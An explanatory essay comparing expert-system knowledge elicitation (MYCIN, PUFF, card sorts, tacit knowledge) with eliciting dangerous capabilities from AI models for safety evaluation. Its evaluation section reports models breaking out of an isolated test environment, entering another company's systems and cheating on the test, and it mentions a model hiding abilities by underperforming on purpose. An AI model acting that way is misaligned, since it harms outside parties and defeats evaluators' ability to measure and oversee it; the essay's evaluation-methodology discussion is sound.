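# What expert-system knowledge elicitation teaches about finding hidden capabilities in AI models

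## What were expert systems, and what does it mean to elicit a capability from an AI model?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying stored rules and facts, most of which came from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the first one in the mid-1960s, and many companies and universities adopted the method in the 1980s. For each program, somebody had to draw out an expert's knowledge and put it into a form a computer could use. People who test AI models for safety now have a task that looks similar. They want to find out what a model can do, but its first answer to a plainly worded request can be a poor guide.

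### The rules and the engine

Two Stanford programs, DENDRAL and MYCIN, set the pattern for expert systems. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, which helped chemists work out the structure of unknown organic molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN grew out of it in the early 1970s and advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium for certain. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug from early clues.

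MYCIN's knowledge of those clues eventually came to about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives RULE036 as a typical one. Reworded a little, it runs:

> IF the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a staining test),
> AND it is rod-shaped,
> AND it grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is some evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its designers based it loosely on probability theory, but it is not strictly a probability. The facts a rule uses also have certainty factors. The program treats the three conditions together as only as certain as the least certain one, so if the physician is only fairly sure of the organism's shape, the program makes the conclusion less certain too.

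The rules make up the knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, determines which rules to try and in what order. MYCIN's engine worked backward from a goal. If the goal is to identify the organism, the engine retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including RULE036, and checks each rule's conditions one by one. RULE036's first condition concerns the Gram stain, so determining the stain becomes a new goal with its own rules. If no rule yields the answer, the program prompts the physician for it. If the physician doesn't know, the engine skips the rule that needed the answer.

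Keeping the two parts separate made the knowledge much easier to change. In the earliest version of DENDRAL, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, which a programmer had to edit whenever a new element or isotope came up. With MYCIN, people could add or alter a rule without changing the engine. They could also replace all the rules to work on a different subject. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described PUFF, which his group made by removing the infectious-disease rules from a version of MYCIN and adding 55 rules about lung disease from a specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The group then tested PUFF on 150 cases that had not been used to write the rules. Its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined.

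MYCIN did well in a blinded trial. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight outside specialists judge treatments for ten difficult meningitis cases, without telling them that one of the ten prescribers was a program. The specialists found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. Ten cases is a small sample. No prescriber scored above 65 percent, which probably reflects disagreement among specialists about hard cases as well as the prescribers' skill.

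Feigenbaum argued from his laboratory's experience that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from its reasoning method. Much earlier AI research had looked for general methods that would work on any problem. Feigenbaum and his colleagues replied that human beings, the best general problem-solvers known, are weak outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Feigenbaum, calls Feigenbaum's claim the Knowledge Principle and states that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates if it is to do a complex task well.

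PUFF is decent evidence for the principle, since new rules were enough to give the same engine a new specialty. It is weaker evidence for the "only very secondarily" part, because the project did not hold the rules fixed and vary the engine. Feigenbaum offered the claim as a hypothesis.

### What a knowledge engineer did all day

If an expert system's power lies in its knowledge, someone has to collect that knowledge. This was the job of the knowledge engineer, a term coined by Feigenbaum, who questioned experts and wrote what they knew into the program. Knowledge can also come from textbooks, manuals and records, but *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt's later guide to the craft, reserves the term "knowledge elicitation" for gathering knowledge through direct interaction with an expert.

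Most engineers started with an interview. Shadbolt prints part of a real one, with a geologist. The engineer asked what the geologist would do at this stage, and the geologist said to look at the grain size of the rock. When the engineer asked why, the geologist explained that fine grain means the rock cooled quickly near the surface, while coarse crystals mean it cooled slowly, deeper down. The engineer then asked if there were alternatives to coarse and fine, and the geologist described glasses, which cool so fast that they show no structure. From this exchange the engineer could write several rules, for instance that a rock with large grains is plutonic, meaning that it formed deep underground.

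The glasses came up only because the engineer asked about alternatives. Shadbolt recommends a fixed set of such questions. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns an assertion into a rule, asking "When would you do that?" shows how general the rule is, and asking for an unusual case reveals the exceptions.

The engineer then had to enter the rule into the machine. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, describes how this worked in the 1974 version. The user typed a rule in near-English, and the program printed back its own version for approval. The chapter's example has the same three conditions as RULE036, and adds that the organism came from the blood and probably entered the body through the gut. With those two extra facts, the user put the certainty at 9 out of 10, compared with 0.6 in RULE036. Experts found it hard to give such numbers. Some could settle on one only after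 looking at similar rules and judging whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker.

After that came a cycle that the MYCIN team went through over and over:

1. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer made the changes.
3. The engineer reran old cases to see whether anything had broken.
4. If something had, the two of them talked it over and went back to the start.
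5. If nothing had, the expert tried new cases until a problem turned up, and that too sent them back to the start.
6. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had gone through without trouble.

The team considered the slowness of this loop a key problem in building an expert system. Work outside the loop also took a lot of time, because the experts kept suggesting new kinds of knowledge that the system couldn't use until programmers changed the code.

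People in the field came to speak of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the claim that getting knowledge from experts was the slowest and hardest part of building an expert system. The MYCIN team traced the problem back to the early work on DENDRAL. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, already called it "well-known and crucial". Feigenbaum thought part of the problem was that experts know more than they realize.

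The severity of the bottleneck seems to have varied a good deal. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than ten person-weeks of engineering, which Feigenbaum presented as a surprise. But the team had a finished engine to start from and 100 cases chosen to span the range of lung disease. Even so, gaps in the rules sometimes surprised or frustrated the expert, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from those rules. Running cases showed the team what the interviews had missed.

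### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

Developers train a present-day AI model on enormous amounts of text and other data instead of writing it a list of rules. What the model learns is spread over billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a physician could read RULE036. So people find out what a model can do mostly by giving it tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into critical computer systems or making a biological weapon.

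*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates this question from whether a model behaves as its developers intended. A model that follows instructions perfectly can still help a criminal. The guide recommends that evaluators first name a particular harm and the people who might cause it, then ask which obstacle the model removes for them. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but it may be more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

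Developers run many of these tests before they release a model, and they compare the results with risk thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a government has decided that stronger safeguards are needed. Developers may release a model that falls below a threshold with lighter protections. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation makes claims about such thresholds more accurate. The institute's findings inform the government's understanding of AI risk, so a falsely low score from its evaluators would give the government false reassurance.

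Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. The simplest method is prompting, or changing the wording of the request, for example by telling the model to break the problem into steps. Evaluators can also let the model try many times and keep the best answer. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can run a command, look at the result and try again. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. The institute leaves fine-tuning off its own list of techniques, but reports that elicitation can still improve performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

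The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. If *s* is the test score and *s\** is the best score the model could reach with any elicitation available to a given user, the gap is *s\** − *s*. Evaluators observe only *s*. A better prompt or scaffold may raise it, but no score rules out further improvement. The gap also depends on the user because, as the AI Security Institute points out, malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The same model can have a small gap for an amateur and a large one for a well-funded team.

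A test score is therefore best read as a lower bound on a model's ability, provided the model didn't cheat. Cheating can make the score overstate the model's ability at the task the evaluators set. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In this case, the cheating was also striking evidence of the kind of ability the evaluators were trying to measure.

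### Where the two tasks are alike and where they differ

Neither the AI Security Institute's protocol nor the CSIS guide mentions expert systems, so the comparison is an inference from setting the two practices side by side. The main likeness is that the questioner has only behaviour to go on, and a poor result may be the fault of the questioning. If the engineer had not asked about alternatives, glasses would have been missing from the geologist's rules, and nothing in the transcript would have pointed to the omission. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt and no tools runs the same risk. (The likeness has limits, since a developer can also retrain a model or examine its internal activity, and no one could do that to a geologist.)

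Knowledge engineers had an advantage over evaluators because they already knew that the ability was there. PUFF's expert interpreted lung tests for a living. When an expert like that could not explain a diagnosis, the engineer could be fairly confident that there was something to explain and that the interview had failed to uncover it. Evaluators are still trying to find out whether a model has the ability. When a model fails a test, they cannot tell from the failure alone whether it is unable to do the task or they tested it badly.

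Knowledge engineers wanted rules that people could read and correct, and they needed only enough of the expert's knowledge for the program to handle its cases. Evaluators want to know the most that a model could do, and often don't need to know how it does it. Looking for this maximum makes it harder to know when to stop, because one clean success can show that a capability exists, but no number of failures quite rules it out. Failures are stronger evidence when the attempts were strong and varied.

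The mistakes are also discovered differently. A gap in MYCIN's rules was likely to show up as bad advice on a later test case, where an expert could correct it. If evaluators miss a capability, the first person to find it may be someone who wants to use it.

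## Why could human experts not say everything they knew?

Feigenbaum's remark that experts know more than they realize is consistent with the gaps in PUFF's rules but doesn't explain them. Practice can make a skill so automatic that the expert no longer notices its steps. Other knowledge was never verbal. Experts may also have trouble remembering in an interview what they do at work, and sometimes a colleague has the missing knowledge. These causes often occur together, but asking a better question helps with some of them much more than with others.

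### Skill that practice has made automatic

*Modeling Expertise*, a 1991 chapter from the US National Research Council, explains skill as the use of rules much like MYCIN's. With repeated use, several rules merge into one larger rule that contains all their conditions. When the expert sees those conditions, the whole sequence of actions follows automatically.

The chapter's example of a faulty instrument panel illustrates this. A trainee might check the power supply because a light is flashing, swap a circuit board because a dial is off, and reset a gauge because an alarm is sounding. An expert who has met the fault many times may recognise it and do all three. If a knowledge engineer asks why the board came second, the expert may have no separate reasoning step to report.

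The same chapter cites a study in which expert dermatologists recognised typical skin diseases faster and more accurately than novices, but were slower than novices on atypical cases. The chapter's explanation is that atypical cases made the experts reason step by step again. That gives a knowledge engineer another reason to ask about unusual cases.

Shadbolt found that some experts attributed complex decisions to a hunch, or said only that the answer was obvious, even though they had explicitly learned the relevant knowledge years before. Others gave a reason that turned out to be spurious. The hardest experts to interview were the pure performers, whom Shadbolt calls samurai. When asked what they know, they tend to respond by doing the task.

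### What surgeons leave out

Researchers at the University of Southern California measured how much experts omit. Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. They then interviewed the same three using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods for drawing out the actions and decisions in a task. They also recruited three more surgeons for interviews of this kind and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. The transcripts of the teaching sessions fell well short of it:

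| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Action | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained how to carry out an action for fewer than four of the 27 action steps. In the later interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 with it. So they could put 11 of the missing steps into words when prompted, but they still left out the other 15.

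These percentages come from very few people. With three surgeons and five decision steps, 73 percent means 11 omissions out of a possible 15. The researchers also scored transcripts, so a step that a surgeon showed by hand without mentioning it would probably have counted as omitted. The reference list came from interviews, so it leaves out any knowledge that no surgeon could put into words. If there was such knowledge, the true omission rate is higher than the table shows. But a list that combines several surgeons' accounts may include steps that one of them would reasonably skip, which would make the rate look too high.

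An earlier study by an overlapping group found a similar figure for a different operation. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with surgical instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a structured interview using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. The description from the interview was about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others, but because only one surgeon was interviewed, the difference could be due to the surgeon rather than the method.

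A later review, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, states that medical experts "typically" fail to describe about 70 percent of the critical decisions in a task. If that statement rests on studies like these two, with a handful of surgeons and two emergency operations, the evidence is weak for such a general claim. The two studies do support the weaker claim that experts can unintentionally omit a large share of a procedure.

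What experts leave out seems to matter to learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either ordinary teaching of the cricothyrotomy or teaching based on interviews with six experts. Surgeons who did not know which teaching each trainee had received then watched them operate on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19 on a checklist, against 15.14 for the others, but the groups did not differ significantly on a written test. Part of the gain may have come from the teacher, since the interview-based group's instructor was one of the six experts and the other instructor had not seen the new material.

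### Knowledge that was never in words

A surgeon who has forgotten the steps could once describe them, but the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in abilities that people had never been able to put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", which he later shortened to the slogan that we can know more than we can tell. People now use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that shows in what someone does but that the person has not stated or cannot state.

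In Polanyi's best-known example, a cyclist can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how to keep it upright. Recognising a face is similar. Any description of a friend would fit millions of strangers, yet most people can pick out the friend at a glance. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. For Polanyi, medical diagnosis is the same kind of skill, which is why students have to practise it at the bedside as well as read about symptoms.

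Polanyi held that people cannot fully attend to a clue while using it as a clue, so they often cannot say what the clues were. A doctor relies on many small clues while attending to the disease they point to, just as a batsman relies on the bat while watching the ball and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead.

Some experiments support at least part of this. In one that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Chess gives indirect evidence that much expertise consists of stored patterns. *Modeling Expertise* reports that after seeing a middle-game position for five seconds, expert players could put about 25 pieces back in place, while novices managed five or six. When the experimenters arranged the pieces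 at random, the experts did no better than the novices. The experts had evidently learned what real positions look like, which is hard to state as a list of rules.

### The wrong place, or the wrong person

People recall information best in the setting where they learned it. Shadbolt infers that an expert in an interview may not recall everything that comes to mind on the job. Clark's study fits this account, since surgeons who had instruments in front of them gave more complete descriptions than those who had none. *Modeling Expertise* mentions a related result with telephone operators, who mostly gave facts when researchers asked them to identify the features of a telephone system, but showed the procedures they used when asked to act in specified situations.

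Shadbolt notes that the knowledge needed for a system is often spread across an organisation, and that the experts who hold parts of it may disagree. An engineer cannot learn what only one expert knows by questioning another more skilfully.

### Could anyone write it all down?

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps it from being stated. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that *relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to know. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences", and the term fits the geologist who mentioned glasses only when the engineer asked about alternatives. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as balance does. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. In Collins's example of a master baker, a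 machine can take over much of the baking, but the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable comes from the people who make and eat bread. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) reports that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge.

Collins believes that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do the same for collective tacit knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He allows that this could change, since some genius may yet explain social life scientifically.

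The argument that somatic knowledge can be written down rests largely on a formula Polanyi gave for cycling. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by working this out, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might, and concludes that this part of cycling is not so tacit. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins has confused the knowledge with the task, since a robot that rides by formula doesn't change what the human cyclist knows or can say.

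Thornton seems right about the cyclist, but Collins's question was closer to what knowledge engineers needed to know. They wanted instructions that would make a machine do the job, and they asked experts only as a way to get them. Even if an expert could not give those instructions, someone else might have been able to write them.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that nobody can fully put the most valuable skills into words. Cheng rejects the usual explanation that experts have too much to write down. The paper's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and argues that no number of separate IF-THEN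 rules can capture it. If so, the obstacle is structural, and faster computers or better recording would never remove it.

The paper supports this with a proof by contradiction about large language models (LLMs). If a set of human-readable rules completely described what an LLM does, it would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have turned out to be strictly weaker than LLMs, so no such rule set can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of LLMs are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

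The proof doesn't work as it stands. The expert systems that turned out weaker were the ones people managed to build, such as MYCIN with its 500 or so rules, and they are poor evidence about a set of a billion rules. A computer also runs an LLM by doing arithmetic on stored numbers of limited precision, so anyone with the file and the program already has a complete description of it in discrete symbols. No one could read and understand the whole description, but that is at least partly because of its size, which is the explanation Cheng set out to replace. Even a sound version of the proof would show only that rules can't capture some capabilities. Rules could still capture other valuable ones, as PUFF's 55 rules did.

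The argument from coupling has a similar weakness. The cycling formula captures in one short line how lean, speed and curve continuously depend on one another. IF-THEN rules can only approximate that relation, which Cheng compares to copying an oil painting in ever smaller mosaic tiles. But if smaller tiles always improve the copy, the remaining difficulty is the number of rules needed. Cheng lists seven things that affect Cook Ding's cut, and ten settings for each would give ten million combinations, far too many to cover in any interview. Cheng's better point is that nobody can be certain the detail the rules leave out is unimportant. Running the rules on new cases, as PUFF's team did, can partly test this.

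So Cheng has good grounds for thinking that interviews will never yield a usable rulebook for some skills, but has not shown that such a rulebook is impossible in principle. Coupling also doesn't explain why surgeons left out 11 steps that they supplied as soon as an interviewer prompted them.

### Which causes could affect a language model?

Cheng applies the idea directly to language models, arguing that something is lost when a model turns its continuous internal states into separate words. Polanyi, Collins and the surgical researchers were not writing about language models, so applying the causes they describe to these models is an inference.

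Knowledge that was never in words has the closest parallel in AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs improve, and it doesn't require the model to be able to state what it has learned. Automatic skill is a looser match, because people often begin with explicit steps that practice then merges. In both cases, an evaluator who asks a model to perform the task is in a much better position than one who asks it to describe its method, just as Polanyi's cyclist can demonstrate riding but can't explain balance.

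Dependence on context is more worrying, because it could hide an ability even from a test of performance. A model given only a question may not show what it would do with files, tools and a realistic task, much as the surgeons said less without their instruments. The comparison is imperfect, since a tool can also add an ability that the model lacked. Mismatched saliences can arise without a body or a community, so a model could leave out something important just because nothing in the question indicated that it mattered. Collins also counts secrets as relational knowledge, and that category would include an ability that a model hid by underperforming on purpose.

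Somatic knowledge is different because it depends on having a body. In Campbell's checklist, the surgeon confirms the place for the second cut by touch, and a model without hands can at most repeat what people have written about how that feels. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) lists physical grounding, tacit experimental understanding and social intelligence among the areas where human scientists are still better than AI, but gives this as a judgement, without measurements.

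In discussing collective knowledge, Collins holds that machines should not be said to know anything, because they do not share our social life. An evaluator doesn't have to settle that question, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not it "knows" how. How much of a community's knowledge has reached the training data matters more. A model can draw on the writings of far more people than any knowledge engineer could interview, which partly overcomes the problem of knowledge being spread across many people. It is more likely to lack knowledge that those people passed on only by showing one another.

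## Which ways of drawing out expertise worked best?

No single technique worked best. In experiments from the late 1980s, structured interviews and artificial exercises such as card sorting produced more rules for the time spent than open conversation or thinking aloud. But even people who knew nothing about a subject could supply plausible rules. In the few studies that compared accuracy, programs were more accurate when they learned from people's decisions than when they followed the rules people gave for those decisions.

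### Interviews, incidents and thinking aloud

The least structured kind of interview has no agenda. Shadbolt recommends it for building rapport and getting a first view of the subject. But experts may dwell on whatever interests them, so the transcripts can be patchy and hard to combine with those of other experts.

In a structured interview, the expert first spends about ten minutes outlining the task, including the possible outcomes, the things they depend on and the main rules connecting the two. The engineer then asks a fixed set of questions about each rule, like the one that led the geologist to mention glasses, to find out where the rule applies and where it fails. They repeat this process until the expert has nothing to add. Some engineers also used "teachback", in which the engineer explains the material to the expert, who corrects any mistakes.

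In a think-aloud session, the expert talks while solving a real problem instead of answering questions in an interview. The engineer records the session and breaks the transcript into facts, rules and steps, a method called protocol analysis. In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist picks up a specimen, remarks on its coarse grain and big crystals, and immediately names it as Shap granite because "everybody's seen" it. The geologist then mentions the quartz and the flakes of mica. An engineer could write rules from all these features, but the geologist had recognised the rock before mentioning the quartz or mica.

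Protocol analysis can show when an expert uses a piece of knowledge, and it lets the engineer check whether experts do what they say they do. It also takes a long time, so it covers few problems, and talking can spoil the performance. A driver who attends to every gear change and engine sound drives worse. A second expert can give the commentary instead, but may attribute the wrong reasons to the first. (How far to trust any such account is a dispute of its own.)

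Two other techniques use hard cases. The psychologist Robert Hoffman gave experts "tough cases" because he reasoned that difficulty makes people work through steps they normally skip, as it did with the dermatologists. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method, which starts from a real incident in the expert's past. The engineer takes the expert through the incident three times, first to set out a timeline of the decisions, then to add detail with questions such as what the expert could see, hear or smell, and finally to ask what might have gone differently, including what a novice would have got wrong. A session takes about two hours. Researchers have used the method with firefighters, military planners and people working in acute medical care. Shadbolt found that experts with heavy workloads sometimes merged several incidents and became confused when asked for the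 timeline.

### Sorting rocks and rating planets

In contrived tasks, experts do something unfamiliar. In a card sort, the engineer writes the names of things in the expert's field on cards, and the expert sorts them into piles and names each pile. The expert then sorts the cards again on a different basis, repeating this until no new basis comes to mind. One geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks in seven ways, including by grain size, colour and density. Together, the seven sorts give a rule for each rock. Andesite, for example, is fine-grained, medium in colour and density, and formed at the surface. It contains no olivine, may contain quartz, and is less than 68 percent silica.

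The results also show which distinctions the expert has not yet explained. The expert put three of the 18 rocks (dunite, lherzolite and peridotite) in the same pile in all seven sorts, so no rule drawn from these sorts could distinguish them. The engineer would have to ask for another sort or ask the expert directly how the three differ.

A laddered grid is a map of the subject that the engineer and expert draw together. The engineer moves down the map by asking for examples of a class, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several items have in common. In Shadbolt's example, the geologist calls dacite and granodiorite medium-grained and microgranite fine-grained, but the card sort had dacite as fine, granodiorite as coarse and microgranite as medium. Whether or not the same geologist did both exercises, an engineer who used only one would not have known to check these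 grain sizes.

In the limited-information task, the engineer has a problem in mind and answers only what the expert asks, as in twenty questions. In one session, a specialist in factory lighting established that the object was large and wooden, that an inspector had to find pencil marks half an inch long on it, and that the wood was dark. The specialist then identified a contrast problem and wanted to see whether the graphite reflected light. The order of the questions shows what an expert considers first, which may not be clear from a finished set of rules. However, the engineer needs to know the field well enough to answer, and each session covers only one problem.

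The repertory grid comes from the psychology of personality, where George Kelly introduced it in the 1950s. The engineer presents three items and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. An astronomer might pair Mercury with Venus and set Jupiter apart because of its size. Size then becomes a "construct", and the astronomer rates all the other items on it. New sets of three produce new constructs. Suppose the astronomer gives these ratings:

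| Construct | Mercury | Venus | Jupiter | Saturn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size (1 small, 7 large) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Distance from the Sun (1 near, 7 far) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Temperature (1 hot, 7 cold) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A simple way to measure how similar two planets are is to add up the differences between their ratings, divide by the largest possible total, and subtract the result from 1. The largest possible total here is 18, because there are three constructs and two ratings can differ by at most 6 on each. Mercury and Venus differ by 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so they are 1 − 3/18, or 83 percent, similar. Jupiter and Saturn are also 83 percent similar. Mercury and Jupiter differ by 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 and are only 39 percent similar, so the planets fall into two groups.

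The rows can be compared the same way. The distance and temperature rows differ by a total of 2 out of a possible 24, so they are 92 percent similar. This suggests a rule that planets far from the Sun are cold.

Shadbolt prints a fuller grid with seven constructs, in which Jupiter and Saturn are about 82 percent similar and Uranus and Neptune about 88 percent. The two pairs join at about 80 percent, and Shadbolt describes the resulting group, the gas giants, as a newly uncovered concept. Any astronomer could have named the gas giants if asked, so the example illustrates how the method works but is weaker evidence that it can reveal anything hidden. The software also generated the rule that big planets have rings, which held for seven of the eight planets it checked, but with so few planets a rule can easily fit by chance.

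### How much each technique yielded

In the late 1980s, a few researchers began to measure these techniques against each other. Hoffman measured how many informative propositions, roughly statements that were new to the engineer, each technique produced per minute. Thinking aloud and unstructured interviews produced fewer than one, while structured interviews, constrained tasks (such as the limited-information task) and tough cases produced between one and two.

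Shadbolt and the psychologist Mike Burton ran a series of experiments at the University of Nottingham. In the best known, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, compared the structured interview, protocol analysis, card sort and laddered grid. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, give details of the design. The subjects were 16 archaeologists, eight of them experts on Stone Age flint tools and eight on pottery. Each did either an interview or protocol analysis, followed by either a card sort or a laddered grid. The researchers turned everything the archaeologists said into IF-THEN rules and calculated

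gain per minute = number of conditions in the rules ÷ (minutes of elicitation + minutes of transcribing and coding).

Protocol analysis came last, even though it was in common use. It eventually captured a lot of knowledge but took a great deal of work. The two contrived techniques did well, which the experts did not expect. Some felt they were performing badly when they sorted cards. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, had tested an interview, twenty questions and a card sort on industrial lighting. Shadbolt concludes from that work that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value.

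These results come from small groups, and the pattern for flint differed slightly from the pattern for pottery. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts their own rules affected how much they produced, but a later study with 24 subjects found no such effect. The expert's personality may also matter. In another experiment in the series, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but supplied more rules.

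The measure itself favours some techniques. It includes coding time, which counts against unstructured talk because someone has to turn it into rules, while a card sort is nearly in that form already. It excludes the time an engineer spends preparing cards or learning the subject. The number of conditions is also a crude measure. The rule for andesite has seven, but Shadbolt points out that some are redundant, because a fine-grained rock will have formed at the surface anyway. If an engineer coded all 18 rocks that way, one set of sorts would give 126 conditions, many of them redundant.

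### Rules from people who knew nothing

Burton and colleagues also used knowledge elicitation on people who knew nothing about a subject, treating them as if they were experts. These people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone.

This is a serious problem for any measure based on yield. Anyone willing to cooperate can sort objects into piles, label them and describe the differences. Someone who has never studied flint could still guess that sharp edges are for cutting and heavy pieces for pounding, and the engineer could code each guess as a rule. A high count may therefore mean that a technique is good at drawing out knowledge, or only that it gets people to talk in the form of rules, and finding out which requires a separate test of whether the rules are true. If the archaeologists had been guessing, or if their rules had been no better than a layperson's, gain per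 minute could not have revealed it, though the result doesn't show that either was the case.

The same problem could arise with AI models, although Burton and colleagues did not discuss them. A model's long, confident instructions for a laboratory procedure may only sound right, so someone has to check them against the facts or try them out.

Knowledge drawn from real experts is hard to check, because there is seldom a greater expert to mark their answers. The Nottingham group therefore used students, whose teachers could supply a standard. In a study with 32 geology students, the rules from all the students together covered the subject well, but those from any one student covered only about 30 percent of it. The students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so they were using knowledge that the sessions did not bring out. A similar study with 32 geography students gave some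 support to this result. However, students may not solve problems the way experts do.

### Asking in more than one way

If each technique misses a lot, it matters whether they all miss the same things. The differential access hypothesis is that different techniques bring out different kinds of knowledge. Shadbolt credits it to a review by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, *Eliciting knowledge from experts*. For example, a card sort might bring out the categories an expert uses, and thinking aloud might bring out the order in which the expert uses them. If the hypothesis is right, an engineer should choose techniques that cover each other's gaps, and a slow technique could still be worth using if it finds knowledge the others miss.

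The Nottingham experiments give the hypothesis some support. Shadbolt and colleagues report that the contrived tasks tended to add to what the interviews and protocols had produced, and that protocol analysis picked up knowledge that was hard to get otherwise. However, every archaeologist used a natural technique first and a contrived one second. Nobody repeated a technique, so some of what the second session added might have come from any second session. There is still a good case for using several techniques, because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis being exactly right.

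Shadbolt's structured interview ends when the expert clearly has nothing more to add. This is a sensible way to end an interview, but it shows only that the expert has no more answers to those particular questions. A geologist who has nothing more to say about grain size may have plenty to say when handed a rock. The rule can also fail in the other direction. A person with no knowledge can keep inventing answers for as long as the questions continue, so new answers are a reason to continue only if some of them turn out to be right.

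### Learning from what experts did

Another approach is to collect experts' decisions instead of asking them how they decide. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois published a direct comparison of the two methods for diagnosing soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes the resulting program, PLANT/ds, which could use either of two sets of rules.

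Plant pathologists stated the first set of rules. Each rule gives 80 percent of the weight to the important signs of a disease and 20 percent to signs that only help confirm it. For example, a plant with abnormal leaves and mildew on their upper surface in August, in normal weather, has all the important signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs. The powdery mildew rule therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The rule for downy mildew scores 0.79 on the same plant. PLANT/ds lists every diagnosis within 0.2 of the best, so it gives powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

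For the second set, the researchers gave a learning program a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed, and the program worked out rules that fitted them. They then ran both sets on 340 cases:

| Result | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
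| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

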